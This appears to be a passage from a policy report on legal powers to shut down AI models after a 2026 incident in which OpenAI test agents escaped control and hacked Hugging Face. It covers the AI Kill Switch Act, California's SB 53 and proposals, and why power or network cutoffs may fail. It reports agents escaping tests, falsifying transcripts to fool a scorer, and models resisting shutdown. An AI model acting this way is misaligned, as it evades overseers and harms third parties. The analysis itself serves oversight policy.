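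OpenAI then spent several days withdrawing the models involved. It had locked down the main family of research models by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the model most responsible on July 25, and on July 29 it found one more related copy to shut down.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June, but the people who saw the warning signs either lacked the authority to do so or did not think it necessary. The company now plans to list the kinds of misbehavior that staff must report to someone more senior, and to clarify its "decision rights", meaning who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Nuclear plants made a similar change after Three Mile Island, when they adopted common emergency classes with written triggers.

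Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI. It seems fairly reliable on the missed warnings, since a company has little reason to invent them, but METR could not check it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact nonpublic information. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

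### What a public authority could have ordered

During the attack, no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents, because nobody knew they were OpenAI's. Even after July 20, officials had few suitable powers. The police could investigate a break-in. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, directs the defenses of civilian agencies but not of private laboratories. Another export letter like the one in June would not have required OpenAI to end an internal test.

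European officials could not have ordered a recall either, because the EU's recall power had not yet taken effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

A court could have ordered OpenAI to change its practices, and California has asked one to. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Bonta argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance because they could endanger critical infrastructure and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues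 OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and points to its published reports and added safeguards.

The lawsuit may produce a fuller account than METR's because the state can demand documents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI made public only 27 cases of agents slipping out of its control in tests, although it had told investigators about more than 80. Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the state filed the suit four months after the attack, which is far too slow for an emergency.

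### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices.

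A "covered entity" is one that operates such a technology, or a system that includes it, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

The revenue test is badly worded. If "such technology" means a single model, the bill would miss every new model for at least its first few months, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The drafters presumably meant the revenue from all of a company's large AI systems.

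CISA's director would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, on behalf of the Homeland Security Secretary. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that the agency would also determine which incidents count, but the bill does not let it redefine a "covered incident". That term has four parts:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the technology
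- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the technology's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include an AI system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts monitoring or gains access to its own weights without permission.

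Only the second part is a harm trigger. The others depend on behavior and set no minimum level of harm, so an order could come before anyone was hurt. In the earlier example of the company whose payment agents copied themselves without permission, officials could probably act on the first day. The disadvantage is that minor misbehavior also counts. An agent that hid one failed step from a monitoring program would have caused a covered incident, and CISA might receive many such reports.

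None of the four parts counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because researchers often provoke bad behavior to study it. Without the exclusion, the law might have treated Palisade Research's shutdown experiments on o3 as dozens of separate emergencies, which would give companies a reason to test less.

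### What companies would have to be able to do

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the technology down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill does not define "shut down", so a company could dispute whether it includes stopping a model's training.

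The bill also describes measures short of a shutdown for when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident. A company could slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill would only require CISA to consider mandating this graduated framework, although the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents it as something the bill would establish. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not require hospitals, banks or the company itself to have a backup ready.

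The bill's power over individual accounts has received too little attention. A company would have to be able to suspend any user whom the Homeland Security Secretary identified as likely to cause a covered incident, break the law or violate the company's terms of service. An emergency order could also require the company to suspend such a user. The bill gives the user no way to appeal.

### Giving an order and challenging it

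The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement, a presidential declaration or a court's approval. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify the company's compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

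If the Secretary orders a model offline at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the company has until 5 p.m. on Sunday to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

This would improve on the June export letter, which Anthropic had little chance of challenging in court. The company would get an answer within a week, and the Secretary would have to report the order to Congress. But the report has no deadline and the order has no expiry date, whereas emergency regulations in Britain lapse after 30 days. Only the company that received the order has an explicit right to challenge it in court. A hospital that lost the model it relied on would have to hope the company did so, or find another legal basis to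 sue.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue from the technology, but the largest developers could afford to pay that for some time. CISA would also have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a penalty. In an emergency, it would be faster for the attorney general to ask a federal court to enforce the order.

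### Would the July attack have qualified?

The attack did not meet the bill's harm threshold. Nobody reported any deaths, and the damage that Hugging Face described, including access to five customer datasets, was probably well below $100 million. Concealment could be a basis for an order, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though they were trying to fool the test's scorer. Loss of control fits best, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and got around its restrictions to do so.

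OpenAI's lawyers would start with the bill's testing exclusion, which covers red-teaming and "other structured testing." The agents were taking a test throughout. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place in a controlled environment. This implies that other structured testing need not take place in one, so the exclusion could still apply after the agents escaped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions the exclusion alongside the fact that the breach began inside a test.

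The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The exclusion is meant to protect laboratories that provoke bad behavior under controlled conditions, and there is no obvious reason for it to cover a real attack on another company. This seems the better reading, but the text is ambiguous enough that officials might hesitate to act on that reading in an emergency. Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have had models hack other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

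It is unclear whether the bill would apply to the prototype that led the attack, which only a small number of OpenAI's staff used. The bill defines a covered technology only by its computing cost, so the prototype could qualify if it cost enough to develop, and OpenAI is a covered entity because of its other products. But the definition of a covered entity repeatedly refers to "such technology", which suggests that the company must sell the same technology that caused the incident. The sponsors' press release supports this narrower reading by referring to a "deployed" model, as does Lieu's statement to CNBC that the bill applies after a company completes its model.

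GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part in the attack. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied private data. An order about Sol would therefore be easier to defend, but it would not cover the main attacker. The advantage would also disappear if a court took the revenue test literally, because OpenAI had released Sol only that summer.

Finally, the Secretary can issue an order only after the incident has "occurred". OpenAI had already begun stopping the tests by the time it knew what had happened, and a report would not have been due until August 4. An order on July 21 could have made OpenAI lock down the prototype a few days sooner and let CISA check that it had. That would have been useful, but it would not have protected Hugging Face.

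Late May would have been a more useful time to act. The message board and unauthorized internet access began in training runs, so the exclusion for "structured testing" arguably would not have applied. If the prototype was covered, OpenAI would have had until about June 10, a month before the attack, to report what its staff saw. The 15-day reporting deadline could have helped more than the shutdown power. The exclusion would more clearly have covered the warnings on June 27 and July 5, which came from inside a test before another company was affected.

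It is also doubtful that the bill addresses the problem that led Commerce to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as its sponsors say it does. Amazon's researchers were testing the safeguards when they found a way around them, and the model was doing what its users asked, so no covered incident had clearly occurred. The bill also would not let the Secretary act when a foreign state steals a model's weights, unless the model later does one of the four listed things.

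The sponsors could fix the most serious problem by adding one sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects computers outside the test. They could also make the bill cover a company's internal models and require reports when agents escape a test environment, even if nobody outside is affected. Laboratories would still be free to provoke bad behavior in a sealed environment.

### Whether the attack prompted the bill

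Many accounts connect the bill to the attack. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, quotes Lieu describing the bill as a response to a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the bill followed the attack, which lawmakers cite as evidence that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough.

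The text of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)". The agents were still active in Hugging Face's systems that day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days later, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. The attack therefore cannot have prompted the drafting, and the sponsors do not seem to have rewritten the testing exclusion after they learned of it.

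The June export controls are a more likely influence on the bill. The sponsors complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Moran had also been working on related legislation, and in late June introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). These dates also explain why the kill switch bill fits the attack poorly, though the attack probably affected when the sponsors introduced it and certainly affected how they promoted it.

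### The agency that would give the orders

The bill would give CISA three months to write rules on shutting down some of the most complicated software in the world. In an emergency, CISA would have to decide whether a covered incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response, check that the company complied and answer any appeal within five days.

The bill gives CISA no additional money or staff for this, despite the agency's heavy staff losses in the year to June 2026. CISA knows critical infrastructure well, which should help it judge what a shutdown would disrupt. But the bill does not mention the government's main center for testing AI models, which is in the Commerce Department. The Secretary would consult Commerce's leadership, but CISA would need the testers' help before an emergency. Otherwise it would have to rely on the company's account of what its model was doing, as Pennsylvania's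 officials relied on the utility in 1979.

### Support, objections and status

Several AI safety groups support the bill, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to stop their agents will win customers' trust and grow faster. Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls the bill a step in the right direction but wants more done about superintelligent AI. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. However, people can easily support an off switch in a poll without considering who would control it or what else would stop working.

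The bill's name causes trouble abroad. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. The June restrictions had already worried other governments. The bill would give them clearer rules, but it would also confirm that an American official could switch off a service their hospitals use.

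Lieu concedes that the bill does not reach open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, and calls them a "difficult problem".

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Congress is also considering a rival bill that would limit what states can require of AI developers, and Lieu opposes federal rules that stop states from going further. If the Kill Switch Act does not pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House.

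## Order first or court first: California's plan and the federal drafts

Since January 2026, AI developers have had to report certain accidents to California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53, the law that requires these reports, does not let Cal OES order anyone to stop a model. In November 2026 another state agency proposed adding a shutdown power. Orders would take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. Under a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which Politico had published a month earlier, the government would instead have to convince a court before it could block a model.

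### How the reports came to an emergency office

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. Newsom then convened a group of experts. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice and became law on September 29, 2025.

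An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53*, describes a version of the bill in which the attorney general, rather than Cal OES, would receive the reports. That version treated the ability to shut down a model only as something for companies to disclose.

Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the changes included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. Instead, large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* observes that this suddenly made Cal OES an important body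 for governing frontier AI.

An emergency office is a sensible place to send a warning, because a company's lawyers may hesitate to describe an accident to the attorney general, who could sue over it. But Cal OES may pass reports on to other state agencies, which weakens this advantage. The reporting portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page belongs to the state's cybersecurity center. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the first official to read the report might therefore be a cybersecurity specialist. Grundy and Sadler predicted a similar problem for Australia.

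### What a company has to report

The text of the law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

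- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

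Developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four events. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

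So three of the four triggers require actual harm, and this was deliberate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one concession to opponents was to limit some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm." This reduced the reporting burden on companies, but it also removed much of the early warning that an emergency office needs.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or another public safety agency. The most urgent warnings may therefore bypass Cal OES, which coordinates the state's response, whereas a nuclear plant's shift manager knows in advance whom to call.

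OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July shows how much the definitions can miss. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only deception could clearly have made the attack reportable. SB 53's exclusion for tests, which is narrower than the AI Kill Switch Act's, probably would not have applied, because OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking rather than deception. But METR found that the agents had falsified records mainly to fool the test's scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this did not subvert its controls or increase the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES must publish anonymized annual totals starting in 2027.

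Cal OES has to review each report and may send reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security, but the law gives it nothing further to do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the general approach. AI companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. That evidence should also help lawmakers write better rules later.

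Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. The attorney general would have to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and suspicion. ARI is right about the law as it stands. Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Their co-writer Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, which at least suggests that the office is gaining staff who can understand the reports.

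### The September order

Newsom returned to the shutdown question after the summer's break-ins. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He did not declare an emergency or order any company to do anything. He told the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, to consult Cal OES and national experts and report by November 16 on four possible changes to the law:

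- placing outside evaluators inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones

The last item suggests that Newsom's staff doubted whether SB 53 covered the break-ins. CalMatters' *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) pointed out that the third item revived an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the order asked experts only to consider a shutoff.

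The evaluators in the first three items would be "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state certifies under a law Newsom had signed earlier that month. The order gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria and application procedures. Even if the legislature required a switch in January, California would go several months without a certified organization to test it.

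### The November report

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (Government Operations Agency, 2026), appeared on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical systems for governing AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the agency wants the state to set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

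The proposed shutdown power is for emergencies in which the company "cannot or will not" contain the danger itself. A shutdown order would take effect immediately and stay in force during any review. Companies would have to prepare for such an order with containment protocols that outsiders have verified.

The agency wants containment to happen in stages, which is more useful than a single full shutdown. In the earlier example of payment agents that copied themselves, the company might first stop agents from starting new processes, then cut off the 12 affected customers, and shut down the whole service only if those steps failed. An official who could require the first step on Monday might never need to require the last. The agency also recommends shorter reporting deadlines than SB 53 sets, and these matter at least as much as staged containment.

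The condition that the company must have failed to act follows the Cabinet committee's advice after Fukushima to let the operator act first. It protects a company that is already dealing with the problem from a governor who wants to look decisive. But people can disagree about whether a company is cooperating, as they did over Fable 5 in June. Under California's plan, officials might have to decide whether offering a smaller fix than the state wants means a company "will not" act. A statute could avoid much of this argument by letting the official set a written deadline, after which silence or a partial fix would count as a refusal.

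The word "cannot" raises a different problem. If a company has lost the ability to stop its model, an order to stop it achieves nothing. The legislature would have to let the state give orders to other businesses too, such as the owner of the data center.

The agency reportedly did not settle which official would decide. Cal OES receives the reports and has staff used to working at night, but its expertise is in coordinating a response. The Government Operations Agency will oversee the outside evaluators but does not manage emergencies. The governor has the most democratic authority but probably the least time to study the evidence. A workable arrangement would let the head of Cal OES issue a short-term order on the advice of named technical staff and require the governor to confirm it within a day or so. If the legislature left the question open, it would invite the kind of confusion seen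 at Three Mile Island.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Bullock also noticed that the agency left it to the legislature to decide who selects and pays the outside evaluators. The governor's office picked these reactions, so they are poor evidence of what companies or skeptics think, but some include useful detail. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI, supports counting a company as a large developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing can avoid them.

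None of these recommendations binds a company until the legislature acts. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September, and AVERI urged him to call one or use the powers he already has. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature starting in January to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws and let people evaluate models without a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

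Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In response to the complaint about state laws, Anthropic conceded that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That revision would not change the court requirement.

Anthropic has an interest in making its models hard to block, but the June export letter also gave it a fair reason to want a judge involved. A judge would at least have made officials put their evidence in writing.

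Going to court need not take long, since American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle. A government lawyer would have struggled to persuade a judge that the first warning signs at OpenAI in late May meant an imminent catastrophe, though that was when an order would have done the most good. The AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower threshold and does not require a court's approval.

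### When acting before review is worth it

A simple calculation shows where the two approaches differ. Suppose an official must decide whether to shut down a model now or leave it running until a court has ruled. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real. If it is, each hour of waiting does harm *h*, after subtracting the harm an hour of shutdown would do. If it isn't, each hour of shutdown does harm *c*.

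Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *h* an hour, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Acting first is better when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*).

If a mistaken shutdown costs $20 million an hour and waiting costs $180 million, the threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 180), or 10 percent. These figures and the others in the table are invented. The cost of a mistaken shutdown is the same throughout the table.

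| Harm from each hour of waiting | Act first if the chance of real danger is above |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $180 million | 10% |
| $1.98 billion | 1% |

A longer review raises the cost of the wrong choice but does not change the threshold. With a 15 percent chance of real danger and the figures in the middle row of the table, waiting out a 48-hour review has an expected cost of about $1.3 billion, compared with about $820 million for acting first. Requiring a court order first would therefore add about $480 million. If a judge could rule in two hours, the difference would shrink to $20 million. A court-first law with a judge on call might then be worth the small delay, because it also guards against bad orders.

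The first row shows what a demanding standard of proof would imply. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If a judge applied that test to whether a disaster would occur, the government could act only when the chance was above 50 percent. That threshold makes sense only if an hour of waiting is no worse than an hour of mistaken shutdown. A judge could instead accept that a 10 percent chance of disaster is a catastrophic risk, and require only good evidence that the chance is that high. A bill that requires the government to show a "risk" should define the term, because the two readings could lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

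The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. But twenty minutes into a hearing, an AI system might copy itself to computers that nobody can find, and an order would then be too late. Suppose that, if the danger is real, there is a one-in-four chance of this happening during a 48-hour wait, and that it would cause $100 billion in damage. This adds about $520 million to the hourly harm of waiting and lowers the threshold from 10 percent to just under 3 percent. But shutdowns can also do permanent harm that a court can't undo by reversing the order. A patient might die because a hospital's system went offline, or a company might lose customers for good.

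The two sides are also likely to dispute the estimates. In the middle row, a company that puts the danger at 2 percent and an official who puts it at 20 percent can agree on the formula and still reach opposite conclusions. The two sides disagreed similarly about Fable 5, and nobody had a record of similar cases that could settle it. If the order comes first, the official's estimate prevails until someone reviews it, and if the court comes first, the company's does. The company usually knows more about the model, but it also loses money in a shutdown, while much of the harm from waiting falls on other people. This is a good reason to let the official act first when the estimates are far apart, if the official has technical staff who can defend the estimate.

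The formula also assumes that officials make honest mistakes. An official who wanted to punish a company or help its competitor would overstate *p*, and could often get the company to comply by only threatening an order. When OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, courts had no order to review.

For a fast-moving danger, California's sequence seems better, but only with a time limit, which the public summaries of its plan don't mention. The legislature could make every order lapse after, for instance, 72 hours unless a judge extends it, and require the state to file its evidence when it issues the order. The company would then not have to sue to get its product back, whereas it would under the AI Kill Switch Act. For decisions that can wait, such as whether a company may release a new model next month, Anthropic's sequence is reasonable because a few days in court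 do little harm.

### Whose law applies

A shutdown order from California would affect people far beyond the state. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are Californian. If Cal OES told one of them to switch off a model, a hospital in Ohio could lose access to it, and Ohio voters would have no say over the officials responsible. California might also order a model offline while federal agencies were relying on it. These are good arguments for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, at least for shutdown orders.

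Preemption of reporting and auditing rules is harder to justify, because states have used their freedom to try different versions. SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as Singer and colleagues note. From January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, companies would have 15 days to report and would not have to undergo independent audits. The New York and Illinois rules strengthen the case ARI made in November 2025 against using SB 53 as a national standard.

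Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal official shut down a dangerous model, so a bill that overrode state powers now would leave the export rules as the main tool. California has overridden its own cities and counties in the same way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a ban on local regulation of frontier models among the concessions in SB 53. A city council worried about an AI laboratory could no longer regulate it as Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA research in 1977.

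SB 53 also contains a less drastic way to avoid duplication. Cal OES may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A company can then follow the federal rule instead, but breaking it counts as a violation of California law, and Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rule becomes too weak. Congress could apply the same principle to shutdown orders by overriding the states' powers only once a federal official has equivalent powers. The federal reporting rule need not require companies to tell California anything, however, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports about laboratories an hour's drive from its staff. To prevent this, a federal agency that took over the reports would need to forward them to the state the same day.

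## Whether a shutdown order can be carried out

An order to stop an AI system is useful only if somebody can carry it out. A developer that runs the model itself can do so quickly, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models within hours of the June export letter. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine what would happen if the developer could not or would not comply. They conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut off the electricity fast enough, though people often assume the government could do this as a last resort. They also argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

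### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

The paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Step | Who must act | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and cancel the system's credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
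| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, data center operator | Many companies must act, and the legal powers are doubtful |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the system also runs abroad |

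A capable system might also mislead the people responsible for it or move to other computers. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power would probably fail against a system that could act faster than officials.

The paper considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can identify. It sets aside threats to civilization, because officials facing one might ignore the legal obstacles. In its example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized company, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The company runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building that houses many customers' servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments described as consulting fees. The developer cannot stop the agent because the license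 gives it no control over the modified agent or the servers. The company could stop it but has not noticed that anything is wrong.

The contract in this story is believable, and it means the developer has no off switch, contrary to the usual assumption. But once somebody tells the company or the data center's operator what is happening, both have strong reasons to stop the agent. A call to the right person would probably achieve more than an order to the electric utility. Colgan and colleagues largely agree, calling a grid cutoff "at best a weak backstop".

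### The law on cutting power

A fire chief can have the electricity cut off at a burning warehouse because the danger is in the building. In the Brown example, the building is safe, and the people in danger may be thousands of miles away. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer and were not written with this kind of remote harm in mind.

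Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the main federal emergency power over electricity, lets the energy secretary require companies to generate, deliver or transmit power when demand jumps or supply runs short. The Energy Department has generally used it to let power plants run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps, according to Spotlight PA (2026). In May 2026 the secretary applied it to data centers, but only to have them run their own generators. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026) describes a three-day order that allowed PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to direct them onto backup power as a last resort around the point of rolling blackouts. An official could try to stretch this power to cut off a single data center, but a court would probably ask what shortage the order was meant to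 relieve.

Texas comes closest to having a physical switch. A 2025 state law, described in theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, requires customers that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect on or after December 31, 2025, to have equipment that lets the grid reduce their supply in an emergency. Legislators wrote the law for grid emergencies, and it leaves out older and smaller sites, which may well include the rented space in the Brown example. Still, the equipment is evidence that the engineering is manageable. A legislature could make a dangerous AI system a second legal trigger for using it.

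Disconnecting a data center from the internet raises similar doubts. Some of the communications laws that worry the Brennan Center might let a president do it, but Colgan and colleagues consider the available powers ill-suited, untested or both. The attempt could also fail if a single connection were missed.

That leaves the courts, which they consider the realistic route if companies do not act voluntarily, though they worry that a court order would take too long. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order in a few hours, but the government's lawyers would first need to know which building the system was in and who ran it, and finding that out may take longer. Sattler (2026), in *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, points to a critical lack of data on the number, size and location of data centers, and notes that some owners conceal where they plan to build.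 Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the system could be in a much smaller and less visible place than a training site.

### Backup power

Even if officials found the data center and the utility agreed to disconnect it, its batteries and generators would probably take over. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia alone has had three large events of this kind since 2024.

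On July 10, 2024, six successive faults, none longer than 66 milliseconds, lowered the voltage in an area crowded with data centers, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid. According to the American Public Power Association, the data centers' own controls had detected the disturbance and moved the servers to backup power, and the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the demand. A similar amount switched to backup power on February 17, 2025.

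The largest event came on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure took a power line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM reports that data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of the demand on its system at the time, switched to backup power without warning. When the first group disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM's operators brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes.

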